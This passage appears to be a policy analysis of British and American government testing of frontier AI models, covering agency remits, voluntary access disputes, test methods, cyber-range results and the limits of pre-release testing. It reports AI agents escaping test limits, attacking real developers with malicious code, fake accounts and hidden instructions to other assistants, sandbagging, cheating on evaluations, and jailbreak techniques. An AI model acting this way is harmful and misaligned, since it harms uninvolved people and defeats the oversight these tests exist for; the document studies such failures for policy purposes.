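| Subject | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's instructions, June 2025 |
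|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Main government contact for testing and research, with voluntary agreements |
| Security risks | Unclassified tests covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and autonomy | Unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Rights and bias | Tests to cover privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate | Not among the listed tasks |
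| Foreign models | Not among the listed tests | Evaluations of adversaries' AI systems |
| Standards | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | Guidelines, and American dominance of international AI standards |

The removal of rights and bias from CAISI's remit resembles the change to UK AISI's remit four months earlier. An early result of CAISI's new interest in foreign models was its published evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI.

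The Action Plan gave CAISI more of this work. It recommended that the centre lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and help build a wider network of organisations able to evaluate AI. Beyond testing, the plan recommended that NIST and CAISI strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents, according to the House Science Committee.

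### Three more companies in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, including work in classified settings. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

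CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released. The total also included evaluations done after release, and CAISI did not give separate figures, so it is unclear how often officials saw a model before the public did.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation. That may be true of the White House, which was reportedly considering stronger oversight and within weeks would begin to restrict releases, but CAISI was doing the same work with more companies. Its leadership was less stable. Chris Fall had recently become director after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days.

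### The international network

The American institute also helped spread the idea abroad. Its May 2024 plans included a global network of AI safety institutes, building on its work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office, according to the ARC Advisory Group. The network let these bodies compare methods and share research.

Joining the network did not commit a government to testing unreleased models. The reports on Claude and o1 document such tests by Britain and the United States, but an institute could take part by working only on research or standards. Singapore had already set up a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which brought companies, academics and nonprofits together to evaluate models. According to the Center for AI Safety, a paper from that project called for tests of weapons acquisition, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and deception. This is good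 evidence that the list of risks had spread between countries, but weak evidence that other governments were getting models before release. The European AI Office is a different kind of member because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

### Did two administrations make the same choice?

Biden's officials described voluntary promises as a step towards binding rules, while Trump's officials wanted fewer rules. Both administrations kept a small team in the Commerce Department that tested frontier models by agreement with the companies. This is fairly strong evidence that testing had become the default in Washington, since Trump's officials had a reason to stop it and could easily have done so.

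Still, the two administrations' adoption of this approach should not count as two independent choices. Trump's officials inherited a working institute, two signed agreements and an industry that wanted the institute to continue. Keeping all this took little effort and imposed no requirements on the companies. The agreements of May 2026 are better evidence of an independent choice than the institute's survival in 2025, because by then officials were adding to the programme and had rewritten the inherited terms.

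The repeal also made testing look more dominant than it had been under Biden. His order had combined testing with many other measures, including compulsory reporting, which depended on how much computing power a company used rather than on its model's test results. Once that requirement was gone, the voluntary agreements were the main form of oversight left for frontier models. Congress had not made testing before release compulsory, so both administrations had to rely largely on what companies would agree to.

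## Why did testing suit agencies that had no legal powers?

Ministers in London and officials in Washington wanted to act on frontier AI before Parliament or Congress had passed any law about it. Their reasons for choosing testing are scattered across founding papers, letters and speeches. Together, these reasons suggest that governments chose testing because it suited agencies without legal powers, the only kind they could set up quickly.

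The argument is that testing needs no new law because companies can consent to it. A small team of experts can begin within weeks and soon have results to show. The company still decides whether to release the model and takes the blame if that decision proves wrong. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Most of this is true, but it explains how testing began much better than why the agencies still lacked legal powers three years later.

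### Starting without a law

The evidence supports the claim about legislation. UK AISI is part of a government department, and in its founding paper the UK government planned for it to exchange information with companies "on a voluntary basis", within existing privacy and data law. The American institute could start under NIST's existing mandate. The main compulsory element of Biden's policy, the reporting requirement, did not outlast his presidency.

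Ministers can also change an agency without a vote if they didn't need one to set it up, as Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick did when they changed the two institutes' remits in 2025.

Testing took months to start, but that was still fast compared with legislation. Ian Hogarth took over the British taskforce in June 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* places the start of its pre-release testing between October 2023 and February 2024. The American institute took about a year from its announcement to publish its first test of an unreleased model. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Britain had no such law by December 2026.

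Testing was also cheap. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Yet its budget is roughly $80 million a year, and CAISI's is $10 million. In May 2024, UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical people into government for less than companies pay.

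The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an idea of how much an agency with legal powers can cost. Federal law bars companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it, and lets the agency inspect factories. In 2024 the FDA had roughly 18,000 staff and a budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees. CAISI's annual budget would fund the FDA for about half a day. The comparison exaggerates how much legal powers cost, since the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and tobacco, and only a few companies make frontier models. But even a small AI regulator would need inspectors, lawyers and an appeals process, none of which UK AISI needed to start.

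### Consent, publicity and blame

Companies had good reasons to agree to testing, and they gave up very little control by doing so. They receive specialist findings before a launch, which the UK government says strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limit what AI companies can tell each other, so the founding paper suggested that UK AISI could act as a trusted intermediary between them.

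Testing gave ministers results to show for the money they spent. In September 2026 the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that, in UK AISI's tests, the length of cyberattack tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure is useful to a minister, and no incident report could have supplied it.

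The trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. It is therefore much easier for the public to learn that the institute tests models than to learn what it finds about a particular model.

The arrangement also protects officials from blame, at least for releases. If someone uses a tested model in an attack, officials can say that the company, not UK AISI, chose to release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, objected to this division of labour in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", which answers to Parliament.

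Officials can still attract blame for the tests they run. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan listed the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a source of that summer's incidents.

Access to secret information is a convincing reason for governments to test models for weapons and cyberattack risks themselves. Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that state-backed testers have a unique ability to bring national security information into their evaluations. But this reason applies equally to agencies with legal powers, since a licensing authority could employ the same specialists. It also doesn't apply to discrimination or bad medical advice, which people outside government can study at least as well.

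The argument that testing suited agencies without legal powers is also somewhat circular, because governments had chosen to create agencies without them. The British government had a majority in Parliament in 2023 and could have asked it for legal powers. Convenience partly explains that choice, and cognitive capture may too.

### When access failed

Testing is convenient for agencies without legal powers, but it depends on developers' consent. The first public dispute came in spring 2024, when the Commons science committee found that UK AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes the refusals as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, made a similar assumption in remarks carried by Wired-Gov, saying that the summit had produced an agreement "that developers would submit new models".

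The Bletchley statement did not require companies to give access, so a company could refuse without clearly breaking its word. The finding by Clark's committee and Hogarth's report that tests before release were under way can both be true, since one company may grant access while another refuses. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that did not submit their models, and without a law the government could have threatened them with little else.

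TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported on an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March 2025 without details of its safety tests. The signatories said this broke promises Google had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside bodies that had checked the model. The letter was mainly about late disclosure, so it is poor evidence that Google refused access, but it illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to check a voluntary promise when nobody has to publish what was tested and when.

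The most serious interruption came from the White House. By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Commons science committee warned that such restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported.

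On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Stan's summary of that report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also justified the request by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

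Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had announced was available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", and declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether the company withheld any models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

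The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The real gap was probably longer, because 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first. UK AISI continued other work on American models, and on 28 September it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

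### Attempts to change the legal footing

Labour's promised bill was meant to end some of this dependence, but it proved hard to write. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* lists some of the difficulties. People disagreed about which risks were most pressing, and nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to evaluate them. Geopolitics complicated enforcement, as did the gap between what developers knew and what the government knew. Ministers could fairly reply that testing would reduce this uncertainty, but frontier models keep changing, so a government that waits for certainty before legislating may wait indefinitely.

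In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. She said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators. This policy is reasonable when a hospital or bank builds AI into its own systems, but it gives nobody a right to examine a model before anyone uses it.

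Pressure for a law grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In one of them, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. The chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. It proposed banning the most dangerous uses and regulating others according to risk. These proposals are mostly about how people use AI and would not necessarily give UK AISI any right to see a model.

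In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when official and company assessments differ. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment.

The government has so far preferred to wait. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair on 23 September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). UK AISI did not ask for powers either. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026),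 published on 12 October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped instead to develop good practice with them that could later inform formal standards.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed ten principles for responsible AI development in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, had drafted the principles after a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland.

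American legislators tried something more modest in 2024, when a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Either bill would have given the American testing centre a permanent basis in law while leaving its work with companies voluntary, but neither passed before that Congress ended. Permanence would have protected the centre from a hostile commerce secretary without forcing companies to cooperate, which may be why industry groups were happy to ask for it.

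Even a strong British law would have limits because, as the business committee notes, American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, which would give officials leverage over any company that wanted British customers. But such a ban would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. For other models, it could have imposed a legal duty on companies that conflicted with a request from their own government.

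### Does consent bring deeper cooperation?

Defenders of the voluntary approach say it gives testers more access to companies than a legal demand would. A company under compulsion might hand over only what the law required.

UK AISI's record gives this some support. Its staff have tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and worked with Anthropic to study how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. They have also attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The institute signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. A right to inspect finished models would not obviously have covered most of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri criticise the institute's dependence on goodwill but credit its pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

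This is good evidence that testers can get deep access when companies consent, but only weak evidence that they would get less by compulsion. Neither Britain nor the United States has given its testers the power to demand models, so there is no compelled access to compare it with. The list also includes only companies that chose to cooperate.

A law could require every developer to submit a model by a certain date and still leave joint research voluntary. Developers might be less candid if admitting a weakness could lead to a fine, though Parliament could reduce that risk by having different bodies test models and penalise developers. A developer's freedom to refuse under a voluntary system is harder to design around. Anthropic had been sharing unreleased models with UK AISI since 2024, but it still withheld Mythos 5.1, apparently because its own government had asked it to.

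## What happens in a government test, and what have the tests changed?

Most public evidence about government testing comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its methods and many of its results, while its American counterpart has stopped publishing its research. AISI set out its testing procedure in October 2024, after its first year of tests, and said that parts of the procedure were an ideal it had not yet reached.

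### Choosing a model and getting access

Testers first have to decide which models to test. UK AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It can't measure a model's abilities before it has access, so one rough guide is the computing power used in training. The institute's staff admitted that this could miss other risky models. A model trained mainly on biological data, for instance, might need relatively little computing power, and Biden's reporting rule set a much lower threshold for such models.

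The AI Security Institute needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model, but not to test one whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 it tested two such downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported that they did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Once a company has agreed, it supplies the planned release and, ideally, the "helpful only" version too. UK AISI's quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on tailored prompts, new attacks and some expert red-teaming. A large jump in ability calls for full red-teaming and perhaps a trial with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. A company that hands over its model a week before launch has more or less ruled out the slower tests before release.

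### Picking the risks and building the tasks

UK AISI prioritises the risks that could do the most harm, especially where government has special knowledge. For each risk, staff try to work out how a model's help could lead to real harm, then build tasks around the steps where that help would matter. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, for example, they may take prompts from recorded conversations between a model and inexperienced people. They can't safely ask a model to carry out the harm itself, so they use safer tasks that call for similar skills. They then need evidence that success on those tasks is relevant to the real danger.

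The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets on biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Language models mark the answers using guides written by experts, and staff compare these marks with human ones. The method covers many topics quickly, but it doesn't reflect how most people use models, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

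In an agent task, the model receives tools and has to complete a job with several steps. UK AISI's RepliBench tasks cover skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, much as ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 did. In a simplified setting, the model might have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. In another common format, "capture the flag", the model has to find text hidden in a computer system, which makes success easy to check automatically.

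A cyber range is a larger agent task set in a simulated computer network, where the model has to link many steps into one attack and recover when something fails. UK AISI's best-known results of 2026 came from its cyber ranges.

Other tests measure how much a model helps people. In one trial, UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. One group could use frontier models and the other had only the internet. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with a model, not 94%. Someone with feasible instructions still has to carry out the experiment, although UK AISI says its internal studies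 have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Trials like these come closest to testing whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they are too slow to run for every risk or every model.

Finally, testers attack the safeguards. UK AISI's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, and measure how long they take to find one. This took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method for one model, but more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

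### Drawing out ability and scoring it

Elicitation can change a result considerably. In one experiment, UK AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup could also match the old one's performance with about 13% as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A determined attacker could make similar improvements. Testers can overstate a model's ability if they practise on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for each.

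A raw score means little without a comparison. On UK AISI's biology questions, experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38%, so a model that scored 50% would be well ahead of them. Staff compare models with experts or novices, depending on the risk, and with other models. They also have to decide how long the human participants get, whether they can use the internet, and whether they have a reason to try hard, because a model looks more capable when the people it is compared with are tired or can't look things up.

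### What the company and the public learn

In the joint tests of 2024, the company received the findings before launch and the public received a report afterwards. No fixed rule governs publication. UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also says its Trends Report is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Readers can therefore learn how fast the field is moving, but often not which company's safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

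The first edition, from December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. UK AISI's list of publications included no later edition as of November 2026.

| Task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Eleven self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
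| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the expert score in 2022 | About 60% above it |

In September 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every five months. UK AISI had earlier estimated roughly eight months, but it reported in the spring that the pace had quickened.

### The cyber tests of 2026

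UK AISI wrote in the Trends Report that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but this changed within four months of its publication.

UK AISI's test range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. UK AISI counts both complete attacks and the number of steps a model finishes, so a model can earn partial credit.

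Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in three of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, after getting stuck in the part of the network made up of office computers.

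A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, completing The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic also gave this version to its partners, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already become the second model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of 10 attempts according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, though another report put the number at two.

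These ranges had no active defenders and contained weaknesses that UK AISI had planted for the models to find. They were also becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, because they were too easy. So the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research and has no planted route in. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

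*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having separate groups of Windows accounts and computers for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual computers. The model starts on a separate computer connected to the network but has no login details. It succeeds if it recovers the scrambled password, or hash, of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. UK AISI gives the model this goal and no further help.

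OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although UK AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Test and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Anthropic announced the model on 7 April; unclear whether tests began earlier |
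| Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Results published in May; unclear whether partners already had it |
| Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Almost certainly after release in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Probably after release on 3 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Before release, 10–13 November |

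The November dates come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The likely order for the two older models is based on when the range was built. UK AISI began building its harder ranges after publishing the Mythos Preview result in April, so a range that took five months to build was probably not ready before September. Only the GPT-6.2 Astra result clearly comes from a pre-deployment test.

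The attacks were cheap, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costing $168 and taking 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the source of the five-hour figure in many headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI also reported that both models did original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges, by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools.

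UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists many caveats to these results. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect public use. The network had no security staff monitoring it, no cloud services and no real users. Its software updates predated September 2026, and UK AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The models had no internet access, a sensible precaution after an earlier test that summer in which UK AISI's agents had acted against real people.

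A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. This makes the result weaker evidence that a model can break into a company from outside. But if all three models had the same head start, it doesn't easily explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The test is therefore more convincing as a comparison between models than as evidence of how a real company would fare.

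### Weaknesses that companies fixed in 2025

The best evidence that government tests change products came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that British and American testers had found.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining them with a trick that hijacked the model, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found the flaws after its release. The flaws were in the product around the model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

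UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers attacked several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models, some of them before release. They got past early versions by using coded messages and by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. One universal jailbreak worked so well that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

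These are the companies' own accounts, and companies choose which fixes to publicise. Still, the companies describe particular weaknesses and what they changed, and they have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. The accounts are therefore good evidence that testing led to fixes, but much weaker evidence of what share of findings the companies acted on.

The broader improvement in safeguards is harder to credit to the testers. UK AISI says that safeguards against biological misuse improved after new training methods, extra monitoring and more work by companies on finding and fixing jailbreaks. UK AISI's own attacks were part of the work on jailbreaks, but the companies also ran their own, and the Trends Report does not separate the two. UK AISI also found that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts in, and that more capable models are not reliably better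 protected. Outside testers could matter quite a lot if they prompt companies to put in more effort, but nobody has published a measurement of whether they do.

### Has a result delayed or altered a release?

At first, a government test appears to have changed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI finished its Zero Energy runs on 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model after the test, with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

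This shows the order of events, but not that the test caused the change. OpenAI had been preparing for such a model for months. In August it wrote that its own early tests of the first Astra model could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating, the highest level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level, for example, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had already strengthened the first Astra model's safeguards. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, that model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

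UK AISI says its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. This outside check is useful, especially since a company might be tempted to rate its own model too low, but it confirmed a concern OpenAI's tests had already raised. Four days was also very little time to design new safeguards, although OpenAI could have tightened the settings of existing ones.

It is unclear whether UK AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to change anything. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before release, the institute used simulated cyber evaluations to test whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. The model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and in some cases created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI released it on 3 September, and UK AISI published the findings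 on 28 September. The institute ran the test with the filters designed to block such activity turned off, so OpenAI may reasonably have thought that the filters made the release safe enough.

There is no public evidence that a British test prompted Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which the company judged too powerful for general release. UK AISI published its results after Anthropic had announced the model.

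Apart from Washington's restrictions in 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a British or American test result delaying a release. Such a delay could have gone unreported, since a company that postponed a launch for a few days over a confidential finding would have little reason to disclose it. But UK AISI has every reason to publicise its successes, if the company lets it. The lack of a clear example after three years of testing therefore suggests that long delays are rare, but it is almost no evidence about how common short ones are.

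Test results can also matter to people outside the AI companies. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for all organisations and urging them to reassess their defences. They could do so without waiting for a decision from OpenAI, although GPT-6.2 Astra had by then been on sale for about two weeks.

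## What can a test before release fail to show?

GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, which showed that it had the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure was weaker evidence of what that model could do, because more time or a better prompt might have changed the result. Whenever a test finds nothing wrong, the danger may be absent or the testers may have missed it.

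The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also found that testing had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose testers run a model 100 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 100 good runs would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 1% or 2%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of runs.

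Much lower failure rates can still matter. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about 100 times in a million uses, yet a test of 100 runs has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark. But GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the simulated network had a median cost of $168 a run. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, or half the American testing centre's annual budget. Experts who attack a model by hand usually try each scenario only once, according to the AI Security Institute.

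After a model acted against a real software project during a test in July 2026, UK AISI examined whether eight models would attack outsiders during simulated cybersecurity exercises (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and neither did GPT-5.5 in 500. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs, the true rates could still be as high as 1% and 0.6%. Even those limits are probably too low, because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios three or five times. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the limit for both models is closer to 3%.

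The arithmetic also assumes that the test resembles real use. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. But Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's July test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates are not comparable, because the first covers several models and many runs that may have had no internet connection. Still, a failure that is very rare in one set of tests can be common in another.

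Testers can partly address this by looking for conditions that provoke failures, as UK AISI did with its 100 scenarios, rather than waiting for failures to occur by chance. More runs and harsher scenarios can help expose rare failures, but they do little to expose the kinds nobody has imagined.

### Ability that testers do not draw out

In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Such an attacker may have months to try things the testers never thought of.

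Testers normally limit how much computing time an agent can use on a task. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising this limit changed both the models' measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. A low limit can therefore mislead ministers about the pace of improvement as well as about a single model's ability.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has run an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting it. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that reaches the answer through a loophole gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

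More money and staff would probably reduce this limit more than any of the others, but they would not remove it, because testers can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability but can't rule out that it has more. The practical answer is to leave a safety margin, as several developers did in 2025 by adding safeguards against biological misuse.

### A test that reached real people

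From 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents two cyber challenges and access to the live internet. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In 122 attempts, the agents took unsanctioned action on the internet 19 times, according to the incident report that Willison quotes.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

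Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available to invited organisations in June, so this happened after release and is better seen as evidence of what the earlier tests had missed. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four separate incidents in its own cyber tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The auditing had never included a cyber exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

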